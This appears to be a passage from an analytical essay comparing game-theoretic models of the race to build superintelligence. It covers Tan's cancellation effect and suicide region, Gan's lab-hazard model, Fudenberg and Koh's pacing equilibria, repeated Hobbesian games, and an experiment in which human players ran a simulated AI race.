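Those models mostly treat the players as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one state a lead. Each state either races or pauses, and four variables determine which choice is better:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes all
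- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which determines how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning

In this model, a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence in the end, without that risk, whereas in Papenhausen's version of a pause nobody builds anything. This makes mutual restraint more attractive than it would be if the pause removed less of the risk or lasted for ever.

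Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on that scale. They also report that an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Their figure falls within that range, but in the model it represents the difference between a state that races and one that pauses, and none of these surveys asked about that difference.

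The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- Preemption: the only equilibrium is a race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also cases where the states rank the outcomes differently.
- Trust: mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- Subversion: the leading state pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both states pause, and neither needs any assurance that the other will.

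Their appendix gives formulas for the boundaries. For two states with equal capabilities, the formulas yield these values of C:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Greater harm from losing control moves the states from Preemption towards Safe Harmony, and so does a smaller winner's advantage, because coming second is then less disastrous. Greater uncertainty has the same effect because racing then improves a state's chance of winning by less. In the first row, racing against an equal that has paused raises that chance from 50 to 82 per cent, but in the second row only to 68 per cent. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence,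 but their formula always produces a winner, so the variable represents doubt about who will win. A state that thought superintelligence might be impossible would need a different calculation.

Subversion happens only when one state has a substantial lead. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If C is 2, the laggard has little to lose, so this gain is worth the danger. The leader still does better to pause, because it remains the favourite and racing would add to the risk its rival already creates. Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6.

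In this example, a lead removes the need for trust. Once C is above 3.6, the leader will pause no matter what the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, will pause too. Two equal states with the same C could still race out of fear. The example supports Aschenbrenner's hope that a country with a large lead could safely slow down, but only if the laggard also thinks the danger is serious.

The cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable depends a good deal on the assumed 15 per cent risk. In the first row of the table, replacing 15 per cent with 5 per cent raises that cost from 1.6 to 2.9, and replacing it with 30 per cent lowers it to 0.6. The threshold also depends on the structure of the model. Measured from mutual restraint, as in Papenhausen's game, a cost of 1.6 makes catastrophe about four times as bad as winning is good. At the same 15 per cent risk, Papenhausen's formula requires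 catastrophe to be nearly six times as bad, mainly because his lone racer always finishes first, while the lone racer in Roussel and colleagues' model may take the risk and still lose.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see C as higher. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which most Americans said AI threatens humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. (Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) This is decent evidence that more people worry about AI, but much weaker evidence about C, which compares losing control with winning. A government could found a safety institute because it had come to fear AI, and in the same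 year decide that winning was worth more than it had thought. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates.

### Inputs without measurements

Each of these models can produce a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for the governments and companies in the race. Root calls the risks of AGI "not-yet-quantified". The surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite are the nearest thing to an estimate of p, but they do not settle which game applies. Even if everyone accepts that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, which puts the threshold at 10 per cent, the 5 per cent forecasts fall below it and the 31 per cent forecast falls above it.

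Abraham and colleagues' x might be easier to estimate. Someone could compare how quickly labs release models with how much time they spend on testing, and work out roughly how far a developer would fall behind by testing more. A, B and c would still need estimates, and Abraham and colleagues give no values for them.

The ratio of D to W is harder to estimate because measuring it with gambles is circular, a problem that is not specific to AI. One would ask a head of state what chance of doom would make building superintelligence alone exactly as good as having nobody build it. If the answer were 10 per cent, D would be nine times W. But that answer is already the threshold W/(W + D), so the ratio cannot be used to discover the threshold.

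Papenhausen's formula therefore splits the question of which outcome a player prefers into two questions it leaves open, which are how much danger the player sees in racing alone and how much the player would accept in order to win. People who disagree about the game can then find out which of the two they disagree about. A leader who sees a 20 per cent chance of doom and would accept 30 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who sees 5 per cent and would accept only 1 per cent is in an assurance game, even though the first is far more frightened of AI.

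## Why a shared catastrophe may fail to restrain a racer

A developer can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse to slow down. It may argue that its rival will build the technology anyway, and that a disaster would reach everyone, whoever caused it. Holding back would then give up the chance of winning without making anybody safer. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped build the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, uses this reasoning in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* to explain why firms in the model may race at an expected loss. Since a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

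### The cancellation effect

David Tan, a finance researcher, turns this reply into a formal result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two players are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. As in Papenhausen's game, let W be the value of AGI that stays under control, p the chance that the leader loses control, and D what each player then loses. Let k be the leader's cost of deployment, and f the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The payoffs are:

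- Leader: (1 − p)(1 − f)W − pD − k
- Follower: (1 − p)fW − pD

Leading is therefore better than following by

(1 − p)(1 − 2f)W − k.

The term −pD appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the difference. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose W = 1, D = 9, p is 20 per cent, k = 0.1 and the winner takes everything, so f = 0. The leader expects −1.1 and the follower −1.8, so leading is better by 0.7. If D rises to 99, the payoffs fall to −19.1 and −19.8, but leading is still better by 0.7.

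Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival doesn't strike either, so only the payoff from attacking includes the risk of destruction. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

In the example, a player would rather lead than follow whenever the prize is worth more than 0.125, but deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 2.375. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. In it, each player deploys to avoid coming second, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Making the catastrophe worse by raising D from 9 to 99 extends the region up to a prize of about 25. More races then become irrational for the players as a group, but neither player gains a reason to stop.

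### The option of neither building

Tan's model and Papenhausen's agree about the payoffs, although Tan's result seems to contradict Papenhausen's finding that racing stops being dominant once the danger is large enough. A player in the suicide region expects less than 0 from deploying alone, and both players would get 0 if neither deployed, so T is below R. Being first is still better than being second, so P is above S. These payoffs form an assurance game, and if deployment costs nothing, the upper edge of Tan's region is Papenhausen's threshold rearranged.

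They disagree about what the rival will do. If the rival is going to race, a player compares P with S, and both contain the danger. If the rival holds back, the player compares T with R, and only T contains it. Using the payoffs from Papenhausen's game, with W = 1 and a 20 per cent chance of doom, the gain from racing is:

| D | Rival holds back (T − R) | Rival races (P − S) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
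| 9 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 99 | −19 | 0.8 |

The cancellation holds all the way down the last column and nowhere in the middle one. A player who thinks the rival will hold back with probability q gains, on average,

(1 − p)W − qpD

from racing. The catastrophe counts in proportion to q, and disappears completely only when q is 0. With D at 9, the player should hold back if the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do so. With D at 99, about 4 per cent is enough. In this game a worse catastrophe can therefore restrain a racer who has even a little hope that the rival will stop.

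Tan openly assumes that q is 0. He distinguishes his model from the one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins, and says that in his model the opponent accelerates by default. That may describe the present fairly, but Tan assumes that a rival will race without showing why. He also doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they "fail to alter the underlying symmetric payoff structure". In an assurance game, however, pauses can work without altering the payoffs if they persuade each side that the other will stop.

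Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this. He expects a player to put safety first, even inside the suicide region, if it could confirm that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. He also expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end, because a player that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race, because people would raise their estimate of D, which cancels out. But a warning shot that raised D from 9 to 99 would also lower the confidence required for restraint from 44 per cent to 4 per cent, so it could make an agreement much easier to reach if anyone were seeking one.

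The case for racing is stronger when a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of losing control at 20 per cent and the rival's at 30. By deploying first, it lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 when D is 9 and 9.9 when D is 99. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The catastrophe now counts in favour of racing instead of cancelling out, so the worse a developer expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to race. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. The premium exists only if the less careful rival would otherwise deploy. If the rival is certain to hold back, a developer with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster still does better to hold back too.

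### When a second racer adds to the danger

Even against a rival who races, the catastrophe cancels only if joining the race leaves the danger unchanged. Let a be the amount by which a second racer raises the chance of doom. Racing against a racing rival is then better than holding back by

(1 − p)W − aD.

With W = 1, D = 9 and a 20 per cent chance of doom from one racer, a player should stay out if joining would raise that chance by more than about 9 percentage points. In the earlier case, where each of two AIs could escape control, joining adds 16 points, so restraint was the better choice. If D is 99, an increase of less than one point is enough to make staying out better. The claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference is therefore fragile, because the worse the catastrophe is, the less added risk it takes to make the claim false.

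A second racer could add to the danger by giving the leader less time for safety work, or by building a second AI that might escape. Abraham and colleagues assume that neither happens, but they note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

Roussel and colleagues make the opposite assumption. In their model, a state that pauses while its rival races may still win, and then wins safely, so even a unilateral pause removes some of the danger. Restraint can therefore dominate in their model once losing control is bad enough.

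### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways of closing the suicide region. Both change the difference between leading and following, so they could work even if each player is certain the other will race.

One is a financial liability that only the leader pays. It doesn't cancel, because it isn't part of the follower's payoff. Tan calculates that the liability has to equal 2D for the leader to wait as long as someone who cared equally about both players would want. In the example, it would be 18, and nobody would deploy for a prize worth less than about 4.6.

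No one could collect a fine after the end of the world, so Tan proposes that developers put up the money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This is stricter than his formula, in which the leader pays only if it loses control. If an uncertified deployer always paid, a penalty of 2pD would be enough, which is 3.6 instead of 18.

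Tan concedes that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive, and that even a partial payment would delay deployment somewhat. Liability also requires an authority that can collect the money, and the United States and China have no such authority above them.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives half of it, being first brings no advantage, so nobody has a reason to hurry. In the example, the follower's share must be about 49 per cent to delay deployment as long as the liability of 18 would. The required share rises towards a half as the catastrophe gets worse. A token payment to the follower would therefore delay deployment very little.

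Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share the extraordinary profits that AGI might bring. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies such agreements in an existing model of AI competition. If firms sign before anyone has a clear lead, a windfall clause can in theory guarantee full safety and still raise every firm's expected payoff. Firms gain most from signing when the competition is most dangerous. This is encouraging for companies that want money but less so for states, because a country that had gained the power to dominate its rivals could also refuse to share.

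### Labs that count only their own losses

Dividing the prize equally would not make a lab take into account the harm it does to its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates this neglect of harm to rivals from competition for the prize and estimates how much each contributes to the race.

The model covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Each also puts 5 per cent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Going faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth three times a lab's ordinary value, and finishing earlier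 improves a lab's odds of winning.

A lab that speeds up puts all three labs at risk but counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It also keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner. Gan compares the labs' choices with a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint value. Under this rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 comes from preferring money sooner, 0.5 from ignoring the other labs' losses, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

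The racing labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule cuts research to 0.06 per cent and stretches the period to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 per cent. To see how much of this gap the prize explains, Gan removes the advantage of finishing first and lets the labs choose again:

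| | 75 per cent risk when racing | 25 per cent risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Prize's share of the gap, if removed first | 91 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Prize's share of the gap, if removed second | 39 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Average | 65 per cent | 44 per cent |

The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds. On average, the prize accounts for most of the gap if the race is very dangerous, and less than half if the risk is 25 per cent.

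One lab can do only a little on its own. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the lab cuts only to 10 per cent, its rivals cut only to 46.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a very small cut has no effect on the rivals.

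Extra safety work also has a limited effect while labs can choose their own speed, as they can under the White House accord of September 2026. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise their research share to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. Publishing every discovery immediately would do much more, because no lab could then get ahead. Gan calculates that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. But labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

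### Where the incentive to race comes from

These figures cannot be evidence that labs prefer racing to mutual restraint, because Gan begins with labs that race. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then calculates how much a head start must improve a lab's odds against a rival for labs to choose that share. A year's lead must multiply those odds by 2.5. Nobody has checked whether a year's lead improves the odds that much, or whether labs believe it does.

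This assumption decides which game the labs are in. Suppose each lab can choose only between the racing share of 50 per cent and the common rule's 0.06 per cent, and that its two rivals make the same choice as each other. Gan's payoff formula then gives the following values, as multiples of a lab's ordinary value:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
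| A lead makes no difference to the odds | 1.16 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, restraint is the dominant strategy, even though the dangers are the same and each lab still ignores its rivals' losses.

For some inputs, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes labs put the assumed 50 per cent of their computing power into research. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put in half would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it could. If Gan instead keeps the value of the head start unchanged, all three labs race at the maximum.

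The calculation also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. In that case, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses push the labs past 50 per cent even without a prize for finishing first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are between 5 and 10 per cent. These estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which would probably be more dangerous, but a lab that believed them would want to race in this model even without a prize.

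### What a company can lose

Gan's common rule protects the labs' own value but leaves out everyone else's losses. A company that tries only to maximise profit would also ignore those losses, because it cannot lose more than everything it has, however many people the disaster kills.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is $34 trillion for roughly 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion that faces a 1 per cent chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $10 billion, less than a three-thousandth of the value to Americans of avoiding the risk.

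This makes T much more likely to exceed R for a company than for the society around it. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion if everyone holds back and $5 trillion if it races alone and keeps control. Racing alone gains it $4 trillion if it keeps control and loses it $1 trillion if there is a catastrophe, so by Papenhausen's formula T exceeds R until the chance of catastrophe reaches 80 per cent. The lab would have to count a catastrophe as a loss of $36 trillion to bring that threshold down to 10 per cent. Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence needs a chance of doom "well north of 50%" is therefore plausible for such a company, even if it is far too high for a government that cares about its citizens' lives.

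Extinction would also kill the people who run the company, and they may care about that far more than about its share price. The limit on losses probably matters most for disasters they expect to survive. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a court could collect at most a tenth of that from a trillion-dollar company. Tan's escrow account would make payment more certain, but it could not hold more than the company could put in.

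A limited loss can still be large enough to restrain a company. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

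In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms' profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, that growth is worth the danger, and permanent restraint is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. A leader would then slow down even if its rival never did. The danger depends on the firm in front, so the leader can reduce it until the rival catches up. They add that restraint would be easier still if firms cared about the rest of society's losses.

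So a company's ranking of T and R depends heavily on how much it expects to earn under restraint. If the lab in the example were worth $4 trillion rather than $1 trillion when everyone held back, it would risk $4 trillion to gain another $1 trillion by racing alone. T would then exceed R only if the chance of catastrophe were below 20 per cent.

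## Whether the game is played once

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, whereas in the arguments for dominance each player chooses only once. Neighbours in Hobbes's natural condition may also have time to respond. Someone who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets T at first, but may then have to live beside an enemy.

### Repeated encounters in the natural condition

In a 1983 article and a 1986 book, Gregory Kavka modelled the natural condition as a series of encounters in which people acquire reputations. Schaefer and Sohn find this more realistic than a single game but point out that each encounter is still a prisoner's dilemma. Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) also has the same people face the dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end.

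In *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame*, McLean (1981) asks whether repeating the game indefinitely could explain why people would keep an agreement to obey a sovereign. In *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, Haji (1989) argues that setting up a sovereign seems to involve much the same dilemma as keeping the peace.

Repetition can support peace because a neighbour can retaliate. Suppose that two neighbours each keep the peace until the other attacks, and then attack in every later round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if he is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Lasting peace is then worth

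R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If he attacks, he gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Peace is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, the discount factor δ has to be at least 1/2 for peace to hold. An attacker gains one unit today and loses one unit in every later round. If δ is 0.8, peace is worth 10 and an attack is worth 7, so he should keep the peace. If δ is 0.4, peace is worth about 3.3 and an attack about 3.7.

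All this supposes that the neighbour starts out peaceful. He may be someone who always attacks, and then a person who waits gets S in the first round. With S = 0 and δ = 0.8, the totals for the whole series are:

| | Neighbour waits until attacked | Neighbour always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until attacked | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| Always attack | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

These are the payoffs of an assurance game, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma. A person should wait if he thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that his neighbour will wait too. T > R can therefore hold in each encounter but not over the whole relationship, so anyone who claims that attack dominates has to say whether they mean a single encounter or the relationship as a whole.

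### Peace, war and the fatal first blow

Repeating the game does not help if everyone knows when it will stop. In the last of ten meetings, both people attack because there are no later meetings to consider. Since nothing they do in the ninth meeting can change that, they attack in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that a series of known length is hardly different from a single game if everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. Moehler notes that cooperation can become rational again if people lack full information about one another, though the last few rounds remain a problem.

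If the game repeats with no known end, lasting peace is an equilibrium when people care enough about the future, but so are lasting war and countless patterns in between. Schaefer and Sohn object that such a model predicts neither peace nor war. The model also weakens Hobbes's case for an absolute sovereign, because if repeated dealings can make people obey a ruler, it is hard to see why they could not also make people leave one another alone.

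The outcome may depend on whom people live with. In a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger imagines a world of four people, three of whom always attack. The fourth starts peacefully with each of them and then copies whatever the other did last. He does worst, because he loses the first round with all three and can never make up the loss. In the simulation mentioned earlier, from Peter Vanderschraaf's *War or peace?* (2006), the outcome also depends on how people start. Hampton explained war by arguing that some people are too shortsighted to value later cooperation and the rest attack for fear of meeting them. Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes never blames the war on fools.

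A victim must also survive the attack to retaliate. Suppose that a surprise attack kills half the time, and that the killer then receives 2 in each later round, as he would have at peace. In the example with δ = 0.8, attacking a peaceful neighbour is then worth 9 instead of 7, while waiting for an attacker is worth 2 instead of 4. Mutual peace, worth 10, is still slightly better than attacking a peaceful neighbour, but a person now has to be 75 per cent sure that his neighbour will stay peaceful before it makes sense to do the same, up from 25 per cent. If the first blow always kills, the four totals are T = 11, R = 10, P = 5 and S = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma again.

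Hobbes's reply to the Foole and Kavka's remark about aggressors both imply that other people can still punish a killer. Whether a killing ends the game therefore depends on who else sees it. A man who kills his only neighbour in a remote valley has much less to fear than a man who kills someone in a village.

### A decisive lead as the last round

A decisive lead in AI would work like a fatal first blow, because a rival that has already lost cannot retaliate by racing. Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence this way. If AI improves in small steps, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may, a rival has time to respond.

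The repetition condition shows how much depends on this. Keep the payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that a developer who races for one round against a restrained rival has a probability k of winning for good. If it wins, it gets 3 in every later round. Otherwise both race from then on and get 1. Restraint is then worthwhile only if

δ ≥ 1 / [2(1 − k)].

| Chance that one unanswered round of racing is decisive | Discount factor that restraint requires |
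|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent | 0.56 |
| 25 per cent | 0.67 |
| 40 per cent | 0.83 |
| 50 per cent or more | Restraint never pays |

Supporters of racing therefore need only assume an even chance that a lead would be decisive. Under these payoffs, that is enough to make racing the better choice for any developer that values future payoffs less than present ones.

A round here lasts as long as it takes the rival to notice the racing and respond. Consider a company that values next year's profits half as much as this year's. If its rival needs a year to respond, the company's discount factor is 0.5, which is just enough for restraint when k is 0. If the rival needs only a month, the discount factor between rounds is about 0.94. A month of racing is also much less likely to be decisive than a year. Quicker detection can therefore make restraint the better choice even if the company's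 preferences stay the same.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh, who published their model in September 2026, do away with separate rounds altogether. Four details of the model, which the previous section outlined, matter here:

1. A firm's speed lies between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability grows at that speed, and it can change speed at any moment.
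2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of safety research or for how well institutions have prepared, and the firms cannot affect it.
3. The hazard may grow with the leading firm's distance above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the leader's AI stays dangerous until safety catches up.
4. A firm's profits grow by a rate α with its own capability and shrink by a smaller rate β with its rival's.

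Pacing means keeping capability exactly at the safety threshold, so that it grows at speed g without any danger. Suppose that the firms start there, level with each other, that they discount the future at a rate r, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant h. Per unit of a firm's starting profits, the two futures are worth

pacing value = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

racing value = 1 / [r − (α − β) + h].

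Joint racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) and adds the hazard h. Pacing is therefore the better future if h is at least (1 − g)(α − β). (If the hazard rises with distance instead, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this cutoff is 0.5, as in the previous section's example. Below the cutoff, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, which in a one-shot game is called deadlock. Permanent pacing then cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does.

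When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria, much as in an assurance game. If r is 3 and the hazard is 0.9, the pacing value is 0.4 and the racing value about 0.345, so both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival has caught up and then goes back to racing, while the rival races throughout. The firm is safer for a short period but loses its lead, and it ends up with 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

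The upper cutoff, above which only pacing is an equilibrium, is (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. It does not contain β because it concerns a leader acting alone, whose slowdown does not slow its rival.

T, the payoff from racing alone, does not appear in any of these conditions. Each firm sees the other's progress at once, so one that speeds up gets no time alone in front before its rival can respond. T also stops mattering in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the rounds get shorter, because the discount factor approaches 1 and the condition for restraint is then met whenever R is greater than P. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a wider range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Both firms can pace for ever by threatening to race for ever after any departure from pacing, but only if each always prefers joint pacing to joint racing.

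### What moves the boundaries

Faster progress in safety favours pacing, mainly because firms that keep to the threshold then grow almost as fast as firms that race. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, a race between both firms was the only possible outcome before the rise, but they cannot sustain one after it. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers of a long race.

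Stronger rivalry between the firms lowers only one of the two cutoffs. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The firms gain less from racing together, so a smaller danger is enough for them to prefer pacing. The upper cutoff does not move, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium at the same levels of danger as before.

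The outcome also depends on when the firms begin. If the leader is only slightly above the safety threshold, it may wait while safety and its rival catch up. If it is far above, it would have to go without growth for a long time while its existing AI could still cause a disaster, so it prefers to race forever. Firms that would have paced from the start may therefore refuse to slow down later, when the danger is greater.

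In this model, however, a leading firm earns more than its rival but can never shut it out, and only a disaster can end the game. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but that would require that neither country could ever gain a decisive lead.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies can keep a new model to themselves before they release it, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a fixed lag between development and deployment. During the lag, a firm's new capabilities are invisible to its rival and produce neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up unless the first firm slows down.

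The temptation to race alone therefore returns, and how long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. Their formula gives these limits for the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The model's units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios between times are meaningful. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms have to discover cheating about seven times as fast as at 0.9. They need monitoring most when the danger is just large enough for them to want a slowdown. When the danger is very large, they don't need monitoring, because racing in secret would be against a firm's own interest even if nobody noticed.

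Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless probably makes secrecy look safer than it is, since a company can lose control of an AI it uses only internally.

### A race played for money

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people play a repeated race. They paired people recruited online and asked each to act for a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone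 further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Unsafe play increased a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who never played safe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. One player's carelessness therefore could not wipe out a rival's earnings, as it could in a shared catastrophe.

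A single round, as mentioned earlier, is deadlock, and the risk can change this only over the whole race. For players who are either always safe or always unsafe, Domingos and Han's formulas give these average totals:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60 per cent | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game |
| 90 per cent | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game |

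Domingos and Han call the race a social dilemma whenever the maximum risk is above 13 per cent. But it is a prisoner's dilemma only when that risk is between 13 and about 51 per cent, and none of their three versions falls in that range.

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. In a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which Domingos and Han added after registering their plan, participants chose it 64 per cent of the time.

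The lack of a difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent is surprising. On the table's totals, a player choosing between always safe and always unsafe would need to be 68 per cent sure of a safe rival for safe play to be the better choice at the lower risk, and only 3 per cent sure at the higher one. But players could also mix the two. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step and runs a risk of only 10 per cent. That is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. A little unsafe play was therefore tempting even where constant unsafe play was a very bad choice.

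The clearest other pattern Domingos and Han found in the 2,888 decisions was that players tended to copy their rival. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players whose first move was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. If the players had both played safe on their last move, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, though this result was barely significant. If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the effect disappeared or reversed.

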